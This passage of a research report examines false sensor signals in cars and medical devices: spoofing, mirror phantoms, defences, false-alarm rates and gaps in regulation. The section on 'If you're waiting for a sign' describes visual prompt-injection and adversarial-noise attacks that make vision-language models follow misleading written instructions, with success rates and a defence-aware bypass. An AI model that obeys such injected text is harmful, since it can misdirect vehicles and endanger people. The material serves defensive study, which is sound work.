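Closed-loop simulators can fill part of this gap. *KnowSafe* (2023) describes simulations that shift glucose readings by 32 to 64 mg/dL or keep repeating an old one. With a target of 120, the simple formula predicts upward shifts of this size would leave the patient between 88 and 56, so only the larger ones would cause a low. The researchers use the same simulations for accidental faults and attacks, which makes sense because the pump gives the same dose either way. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) presents a similar simulator that can recreate problems from FDA recalls.

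Patients often assemble these systems themselves, which makes them hard to secure. The app in the 2024 study works with nine models of continuous monitor from several manufacturers, and its developer cannot know which one a patient will connect. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks up known security flaws in such connected equipment and uses a language model to work out how an attacker might exploit them. The tool produced attack scenarios for five FDA-cleared devices. A language model also helped grade the scenarios, and the researchers did not carry out the attacks, so the scenarios are possibilities for manufacturers to check.

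### Where built-in limits fail

A dose cap limits how much insulin a pump can give. In the worked example, a cap of 1 unit would leave the patient at 80 mg/dL instead of 60. But someone whose glucose really was 300 would need 4.5 units to reach the same target, so a cap that low would often leave patients undertreated. A cap high enough to allow that dose would also allow the mistaken 1.5 units. The cap also has to limit the total dose over several hours, or the pump could give the maximum dose repeatedly.

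A rate-of-change check rejects readings that change faster than glucose plausibly can. With a limit of 4 mg/dL per minute, for example, it catches a jump from 120 to 180 mg/dL between readings five minutes apart, which is a rate of 12 mg/dL per minute. An error that grows by 1 mg/dL per minute also reaches 60 mg/dL in an hour but stays under the limit, like the slow drift that can mislead a car's position filter. The check also misses a sensor that has read too low since the patient put it on, and one that has frozen, because neither produces a sudden jump.

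A finger-prick test is a better safeguard because it uses a different device and a drop of blood. Abbott and the FDA advise patients to do one when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. But the FDA also says the Libre 3 sensors are intended to replace blood testing for treatment decisions, so many users will not test routinely. A sleeping patient cannot compare a reading with symptoms, and some people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel the early signs of low glucose.

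Even a correct blood test result can mislead if it ends up in the wrong record. In October 2026, Newsroom America reported a software flaw in a hospital glucose meter that could link results to the wrong patient.

Infusion pumps have a similar weakness. Park and colleagues cite generic safety requirements under which a pump with a flow sensor should sound an alarm if the flow stays more than 10% too high for over 15 minutes. Their laser attack corrupted the sensor that such an alarm would rely on, and their tests lasted only ten minutes, too short to trigger it. They note that a pump can also calculate flow from its motor speed, which the laser cannot change.

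Safety checks can also cause harm. Tandem Diabetes has recalled some of its Mobi insulin pumps because they detect blockages that do not exist and stop delivering insulin until the user responds to an alarm. As of 28 October 2026, the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Stopping insulin delivery is safe when an overdose is suspected, but dangerous if the patient needs insulin and does not hear the alarm.

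### How the evidence for faults and attacks compares

The evidence of harm is far stronger for faults than for attacks. The Libre 3 and Mobi recalls together involve more than 2,100 reported serious injuries, though some may have had other causes. The attacks on heart devices and drip pumps took place in laboratories, and the glucose attack used recorded data. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) surveyed attacks that inject false signals into electronics and wrote that researchers had openly carried them out only in the laboratory. The survey is seven years old, however, and an attack that produced false glucose readings could easily be mistaken for a sensor fault.

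The laboratory attacks give better evidence of cause and effect than recall notices do, because the researchers could switch the interference on and off and watch the device respond. No such test is possible for an individual death described in a recall notice.

Faults also affect many more people at once than attacks do. A fault on one production line affected about 3 million sensors in the United States, while an attacker using the *Ghost Talk* method would have to get within centimetres of each victim and would usually have simpler ways to hurt them.

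This advantage in scale would disappear if an attacker compromised an app or cloud service that calculates doses for thousands of patients. On 2 December 2026, Abbott recalled its Lingo glucose app worldwide because of an unspecified security vulnerability and a fault that can cut the connection to the sensor, according to Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (2026). The recall is Class I, but it is unclear from the notice which of the two problems led to that classification. The notice contains no report of an attack or injury.

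## Can a system detect a corrupted sensor and respond safely?

A system can often detect the kinds of corruption its designers anticipated, but realistic false data may still get through. Responding safely is harder because every response to an alarm, from slowing a car to suspending insulin, carries risks of its own, and some attackers want the car to stop.

### Checking the signal at the source

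Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting make a LiDAR harder to fool, but Sato and colleagues still hid a pedestrian from LiDARs with these features. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that picks new random settings for every shot and aims to accept only echoes of its own laser. Its designers assume that an attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the settings. This is sensible because the defence then doesn't depend on keeping its design secret.

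Software may be able to recover the real echo even after many false pulses have hidden it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* proposes rebuilding the scene from the full waveform, a record of all the light that reached the sensor over time.

A scanner would add a digital signature to a medical image by computing a short code, called a hash, from the file and signing that code with a secret key. The signature would expose the network attack that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated, provided the hospital's software rejected unsigned scans. It would not expose changes that malicious software on the scanner made before signing.

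Tsai and colleagues used hashes to protect the perception software on a small test vehicle. In one test the vehicle detected a malicious change within 0.03 seconds and restored the correct files 0.002 seconds later. But their system checked the files only every one, three or five seconds, so detection would usually take longer. With a five-second interval, the delay would average 2.5 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 34 metres in that time.

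### Testing whether the scene is physically possible

A flat mirror beside the road can make a LiDAR detect a false object. The mirror reflects the LiDAR's pulses onto a real object, such as the approaching car itself, and the LiDAR records a copy of that object behind the mirror. The materials cost tens of dollars. Fingerprinting cannot reject the pulses because they come from the LiDAR itself.

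*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) presents software that removes such phantoms. The software looks for large, flat, upright surfaces and checks any points that appear behind them. A phantom must lie within the mirror's outline as seen from the car. A real object there would be hidden, because the mirror is opaque. The phantom's signal should also be weak, because the light reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light each time, the signal falls to ρ² of its normal strength. The software usually needs at least four scans to confirm a phantom.

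On recordings of nine drives past a real mirror, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and left 99.99% of all other points untouched. Two older checks designed for laser spoofing missed all 191 phantoms, and another could not distinguish phantoms from real vehicles. In a simulator, a car running Autoware stopped for its own reflection in all 20 runs without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 runs with it.

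The team also tested attackers who knew every detail of the software. When these attackers made the phantom about twice as bright, MirrorGuard removed only 82% of the phantom's points in simulation, but the car still did not stop in any of ten drives. The team placed a real pedestrian beside the phantom to see whether the software would delete the pedestrian too. It removed at most 7.2% of the pedestrian's points.

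These results cover a single flat, stationary mirror that makes a phantom object appear, but not curved or moving mirrors, or mirrors that hide a real object. At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in two of ten simulated drives because the phantom appeared in only three scans.

Checking also takes time. Points in suspicious directions reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for other points. If a real pedestrian stood in one of those directions, the car in the earlier braking example would travel another 9 metres during the extra delay, more than the 6.75 metres it had to spare. About 95% of each real scan avoided this delay.

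Other checks look for objects that move implausibly or do not fit their surroundings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such checks work best outdoors, where a scene has many features to compare. Cars can also compare their observations with those of other vehicles, but they need a reliable connection and a reason to trust those vehicles.

### How often a good detector is wrong

Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000. At 10 checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If a real attack happened once in 10,000 hours of driving, there would be about 3,600 false alarms for every real attack.

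Research detectors can be far less accurate. Tsai and colleagues blinded their test vehicle's depth camera with a laser and trained a detector to recognise the attack from the vehicle's behaviour. They report that it missed no attacks but had a false-positive rate of 3.98%, which would mean a false alarm about every 2.5 seconds at 10 checks a second.

Even that rate comes from only part of the data. Across the full dataset, 80.1% of the detector's alarms were correct and it caught 89.4% of attack samples. Given the numbers of attack and normal samples, it must have flagged about 22% of the normal ones, which would mean more than two false alarms a second at the same rate of checking.

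Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the 3.98% rate would produce three in a row only about once every 26 minutes. But low sun can confuse a detector for many checks in a row, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response to an attack.

MirrorGuard removed nothing in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack, but at ten scans a second, that is only about eight minutes of driving. Even if every scan were an independent test, zero errors would only rule out error rates above about one in 1,600 with 95% confidence. A detector with that error rate would make a mistake every 2.7 minutes on average. Bouferroum and colleagues say they still need to test MirrorGuard around glass-fronted buildings and wet roads, which can create harmless reflections.

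### Trusting part of a sensor less

Mud on a lens often spoils only part of the image, so ignoring the whole camera would waste good data. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes VG-SAF, a fusion method that reduces the weight of the damaged region instead. VG-SAF estimates new weights for every frame, unlike the earlier fusion example, where each sensor had a fixed weight.

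To train it, the researchers added eight kinds of simulated damage to camera images and five to LiDAR data. For each pixel, they recorded the severity of the damage, M, from 0 to 1. The network learned to output an uncertainty V for each pixel, with the target

V = V_clean × e^(αM).

With α = 3, a completely destroyed pixel should have about 20 times the uncertainty of a clean one. During driving, VG-SAF gives each region of a sensor's data the weight

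A = t × e^(−ηV),

where t is the system's overall trust in that sensor and η is a learned positive number. If η were 0.1, for example, a region with an uncertainty of 1 would keep 90% of its weight, and a region with an uncertainty of 20 would keep 14%. The value of t always stays between 0.15 and 0.85, so the system never completely ignores a sensor.

Tao and colleagues compared VG-SAF with TransFuser on 36 simulated routes, with the same damage throughout each route. The table shows the average driving scores out of 100.

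| Corrupted sensor | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The researchers repeated the test three times, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points, so chance may explain part of the smaller gains. The comparison also has no run with clean sensors, so some of the improvement could come from better driving in general. VG-SAF's scores are still low, with an average penalty multiplier between 0.47 and 0.53, roughly the penalty for hitting one pedestrian on every route.

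Tao and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A shift in the camera's colours raised the estimated uncertainty by only 10%, so VG-SAF barely responded to it. When a sensor fails completely, the method can no longer identify which regions are reliable. All the results come from simulation.

Their data also show that VG-SAF gave the camera more weight as damage to both sensors increased, even though the camera data were getting worse. VG-SAF divides the weight between the two sensors, and the LiDAR's estimated uncertainty rose faster than the camera's. It also estimates the uncertainty of the whole planned path, which could trigger a fallback when both sensors are poor, but the researchers did not test this.

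A realistic false car may not look damaged, so VG-SAF could give it full weight. The repair that Guo and Song tested for dirty images has a similar limit because it checks only for visible damage. The redesigned fusion in *What Would Trojans Do?* instead checked for disagreement between sensors, but it also rejected some real objects.

### Making the model harder to mislead

In adversarial training, engineers add attacked inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. The model learns to resist similar attacks, but Zhang and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the defence remain a significant challenge.

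Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee for small changes. It runs the model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and chooses the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability pA and the next has pB, no change smaller than the certified radius R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32.

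This radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If every pixel in a 224 × 224 image changes equally, each can change by only 0.0014. The attack in the earlier X-ray example changed every pixel by 0.03, which is 6.7 by this measure, or 21 times the radius. Adding a tumour by changing each pixel in a 20 × 20 patch by 0.3 gives 6, also far outside the guarantee.

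Smoothing guarantees only that the model's answer is stable for images close to the one it received. If that image already shows a false tumour, smoothing can make the wrong diagnosis more stable, and a larger radius would not solve this problem. Smoothing also cannot determine whether a convincing set of LiDAR points came from a real vehicle.

More noise can increase the radius, but it may also hide a small nodule. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) reports that medical vision-language models do not stay accurate under this noise unless developers adapt them. The paper also reports that its adaptation significantly increases certified accuracy, the share of images for which the model's correct answer is guaranteed within a given radius.

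### Separating useful signs from misleading ones

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses three model calls to let a vision-language model follow genuine warnings without obeying every sign. The first lists every sign and piece of text in the image, the second judges whether following them would be helpful or misleading, and the third makes the plan.

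The tests mainly used systems that edit images. Without a defence, a GPT-4o system followed misleading instructions 28.7% of the time under the most effective written attack, and it followed helpful ones, such as copyright warnings, 53.3% of the time. A filter that removed all written instructions reduced both figures to zero. With the three calls, the system followed 0.7% of the misleading instructions and 86.0% of the helpful ones.

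The method worked much less well against invisible noise from an attacker who knew the model's internals. Such attacks on a system using the Qwen model still succeeded 34–56% of the time. Compressing the image as a JPEG reduced their success rate to 3–8%. Attacks designed to survive compression succeeded 6–8% of the time, about twice as often as the others, so knowing the defence helped the attacker.

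For driving, Chang and colleagues give individual examples using edited street photographs. Their system ignored a "TURN RIGHT" billboard and stopped for a "Road Closed" sign. A convincing fake "Road Closed" sign would be harder to reject, because the system cannot tell from the wording who put it there. The three calls also take longer than one, which matters more in a moving car than in image editing.

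A sudden change in a driving model's written explanation could be another warning, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj's findings differ from those of Teymoorianfard and colleagues on how closely such changes match changes in the path.

### What to do after an alarm

The first decision is how long to wait before braking for a detected object. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, put errors directly into the object detections of a simulated car. False objects caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in nearly three-quarters of these cases the object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Waiting 0.3 seconds would therefore avoid many needless stops, but the car in the braking example would travel 4.5 metres in that time, using up two-thirds of its margin for a real pedestrian.

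Missing a real vehicle was worse. When the car ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. Ganiuly and colleagues propose that the car slow down when detections become unstable and begin emergency braking only if an object persists. They report that these safeguards reduced both collisions and false emergency braking.

Stopping in the lane can cause the crash an attacker wants. In the mirror simulations by Bouferroum and colleagues, the car typically stopped for less than a second, but a following car with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds hit it in all five runs. The same could happen if the software detected the phantom but stopped the car as a precaution. An attacker who knew the car would do this could use even an unconvincing phantom, as long as it was suspicious enough to trigger the alarm.

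The response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. A false alarm every 2.8 hours may be tolerable if the car only slows gently, but not if it makes an emergency stop on a motorway. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but the car needs working sensors to find a gap and reach the roadside.

Tsai and colleagues tampered with their test vehicle's main perception program, then switched the vehicle to a backup program. The vehicle kept driving and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds later. Switching programs works when the fault is in the software, but if someone blinds the camera, both programs receive the same bad image.

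Handing control to a person who is watching remotely through the car's cameras has a similar weakness. A driver in the car can look through the windscreen but needs time to understand the situation. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, any warning came too late.

An insulin pump can suspend dosing when its glucose readings look wrong, but stopping insulin can harm a patient who needs it, as with the false blockage alarms in Tandem's Mobi pumps. An attacker could exploit this safeguard by triggering it repeatedly.

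Repeating a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation and can delay treatment for urgent conditions such as a clot in the lung. It may also fail to reveal the attack, because a device hidden between the scanner and the network, like the one Mirsky and colleagues used, can alter the new scan too. Comparing the received scan with the image on the scanner's own computer would be quicker and require no extra radiation, but it would not help if the attacker had also compromised that computer.

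## What harm has been recorded, and what do regulators require?

Nearly all the recorded harm from false sensor readings comes from faults and poor visibility. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone injuring a person by feeding a false signal to sensors in a car or medical device, but such a case could easily go unrecorded under current reporting rules. Safety rules are mostly written as if nobody is attacking the sensors, and cybersecurity rules are mostly written as if an attacker has to break into the electronics.

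### What the record contains

The highest counts of recorded harm are in medicine, above all the injuries associated with Abbott's Libre 3 glucose sensors. The closest equivalent in driving is the US investigation into Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust.

Many other crashes are hard to classify. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports on an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. The five crashes, all into stopped vehicles, killed three people and injured 11. Nothing so far establishes that a false sensor signal caused them, and a car can fail to brake even when it has recorded a clear image of a stopped vehicle.

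Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. The sensors had worked, and US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The error arose later, when the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded her earlier path each time.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from one angle-of-attack sensor on each plane led software to push the nose down repeatedly. The first plane's flight recorder had stored readings from the sensors on both sides, which differed by about 20 degrees. Without those readings, it would have been much harder to show that a sensor was wrong.

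In the best-known case of deliberate interference with robotaxis in service, protesters in San Francisco immobilised the cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This was not spoofing, because the cones were real objects, but it shows that some people will interfere with a car's sensing when it is easy to do.

### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes if the driving system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. AAMVA, which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in the US and Canada, calls the order the "primary structured mechanism" for collecting this data.

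The order covers only physical impacts. A company doesn't have to report that its robotaxi braked hard for a wall that wasn't there unless the braking contributed to a crash, even one between two other vehicles.

The reporting threshold also depends on the type of system. A company must report a crash involving a self-driving system if a vehicle needs towing, and in many cases even if the damage is minor. For systems that a driver must supervise, such as Tesla's, it must report a crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 version for dropping the towing criterion for supervised systems. As a result, if a needless stop causes a moderate rear-end crash, Waymo may have to report it when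 Tesla would not.

Even a crash report may contain little information about the sensors. NHTSA's order requires companies to submit a completed form, but not the camera or LiDAR recordings. A company would most naturally describe a false reading in the written narrative, parts of which it can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. A report could state that a car failed to brake for a pedestrian without showing whether the pedestrian was missing from the LiDAR data. NHTSA can demand more data in an investigation, but it needs a reason to open one.

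Medical reporting is broader in one respect, because US device makers must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. But an altered scan would probably go unreported, because no device would have malfunctioned.

### Safety rules for cars

UN Regulation 157, a vehicle rule of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems. These drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation applies to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Tests check, among other things, whether the sensors detect road users at the distance the manufacturer declares.

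At 130 km/h, that distance must be at least 150 metres. Stopping at the regulation's assumed braking rate of 5 m/s² takes 36.1²/(2 × 5) = 130 metres, which leaves a margin of about 20 metres, or half a second of travel at that speed. An attack that hides a stopped vehicle for longer than that would use up the margin, though the car could still brake harder.

The car must also check itself for failures. The regulation's example is confirming that the system has detected at least one object at the declared distance since the car started. This could reveal a LiDAR that has lost range, but a phantom object at that distance would also pass the check.

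When the car detects a failure, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts slowing to a stop, and at 130 km/h it covers 360 metres in that time. After a severe failure, it may start slowing at once. If the false data look normal, the car doesn't prompt the driver at all.

Regulation 157 does cover one kind of outside physical signal, requiring that magnetic or electrical fields not make the system less effective. Manufacturers show this by complying with UN Regulation 10, on electromagnetic compatibility. However, these tests use standard interference rather than a signal an attacker has designed for a particular circuit, as in *PhantomLiDAR*.

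Two voluntary standards go into more detail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system, such as a camera missing a car in low sun. It covers how such an error passes from sensing through planning to the vehicle's behaviour, but excludes cybersecurity threats. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Regulation 157 explicitly refers to an earlier version of this standard. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety standards to AI components. It covers how inadequate outputs, design errors and hardware failures in these components could make the whole vehicle dangerous.

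### Cybersecurity rules for cars

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components". Manufacturers must assess a long list of threats and protect the vehicle against the relevant ones. Three entries concern false signals, but the prescribed protections suit a network intruder better than someone with a laser:

| Threat in Regulation 155 | Prescribed protection |
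|---|---|
| False satellite-navigation messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Tampering with a sensor, for example with a magnet | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Access controls make sense for a wireless key, but they can't keep a laser pulse from reaching a LiDAR sensor. Ordinary civilian GPS signals are also difficult to verify because they carry no digital signature.

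The regulation requires manufacturers to consider any relevant risk it does not list, and to find another protection if the prescribed one is insufficient. A strict approval authority could therefore ask what happens when someone spoofs the LiDAR. The regulation also suggests, but does not require, comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data.

The required tests are narrower than those in Regulation 157. The manufacturer must test whether its security measures work. The authority then tests a sample of them, concentrating on the highest risks, to verify that they are in place. Neither has to show that the car would still stop for a pedestrian during an attack. Manufacturers must also report new cyberattacks to the authority at least once a year.

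ISO/SAE 21434, the voluntary standard for car cybersecurity, sets out how to analyse threats throughout a vehicle's life. It doesn't require tests for specific attacks, so it covers laser spoofing only if the manufacturer includes that attack in the analysis.

### New UN rules and US policy

A draft UN regulation on automated driving would cover far more than lane keeping. According to a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

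A parallel text, a global technical regulation, is meant for countries that do not use the UN approval system, such as the United States, where it has no force until the government writes it into law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes its requirements as simulation, track and road tests, plus monitoring after the cars go on sale. The manufacturer must also present a safety case for the entire driving task. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

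The new rules would require tests of the whole decision chain and could improve the incident record. UN News (2026) reports that cars must store safety-relevant data for regulators to examine. The usefulness of these data for detecting false signals will depend on whether they include the sensor readings or only the software's interpretation of them.

Cars must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, which could matter a great deal for sensor attacks. Fog makes driving harder for people too, but an infrared laser can hide a pedestrian from a LiDAR without hiding them from a human driver. If regulators apply the comparison to attacks, a car that such a laser can blind would fail it.

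The United States has no binding federal cybersecurity standard for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. The government has begun planning more specific rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that it is working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a September strategy that includes federal safety standards.

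An existing US rule on automatic emergency braking tests the whole chain from sensing to braking, because the car has to brake for vehicles and pedestrians on a track. The tests do not include an attack on the sensors. The rule was due to apply from September 2029, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to delay it.

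### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Manufacturers must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities, provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The section has no provision on false physical signals and doesn't require manufacturers to test whether a false reading would lead to a wrong dose.

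The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices comes closer. It recommends testing a device on data that represent its intended patients, and its list of security threats includes inputs that an attacker has altered to deceive a model, which could include scans. But FDA guidance is not legally binding.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit of these rules about false inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. These inputs need not arrive over a network, so a printed pattern could count. However, the article does not specify a particular test or require any testing of the clinician's final decision.

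The article does not yet apply to these systems. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain safety laws. The original Act included medical devices in the second group, so the 2028 date applies to them if the amendment left them there.

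Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which are in a different part of the Act, but lawmakers have to take the article's requirements into account when they write vehicle rules. The European Union already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

### The gap between the two kinds of rule

The table compares the main rules and standards.

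| Rule or standard | Tests the whole decision chain? | Covers false physical signals from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, for the vehicle | Ordinary electromagnetic interference |
| ISO 21448 | Yes | Natural causes such as glare, not attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components and their effect on the vehicle | No specific attack requirement |
| UN Regulation 155 | No, only security measures | Partly, but mainly through access controls |
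| ISO/SAE 21434 | No set test | Only if the manufacturer's analysis includes them |
| Section 524B | No | Not mentioned |
| FDA draft AI guidance | Recommends tests of the device | Altered inputs, as a security threat |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No set test | Inputs designed to cause errors |

Safety and cybersecurity teams could each follow their own standard correctly and still leave a pedestrian unprotected. Suppose someone beside the road uses a laser to hide the pedestrian from a car's LiDAR. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because the LiDAR has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448 leaves it to cybersecurity engineers because the cause is an attack. Those engineers may find that every electronic component is secure and every internal message is authentic.

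Safety and cybersecurity are handled separately because their risks have to be estimated differently. Safety engineers can estimate how often a part fails or fog occurs, and design for that rate. Attacks have no stable rate, because one that nobody has tried can become common once someone sells the equipment. Cybersecurity engineers therefore assess how difficult an attack would be and how much damage it could do. Sensor spoofing requires both kinds of analysis.

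The same division could affect future incident records. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal on which cybersecurity problems companies should report under the new UN rules. The proposal covers threats to safety-relevant electronic control units, the computers that run a car's functions, and would delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. A company could reasonably conclude that it need not report a laser aimed at a LiDAR, because the laser leaves those computers untouched.

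Regulators could close part of the gap with tests they already use. Regulation 157 requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. In the 2025 road tests, Sato's team hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 km/h. An approval authority could run the pedestrian test once normally and once with a sensor under attack, then check whether the car still stops.
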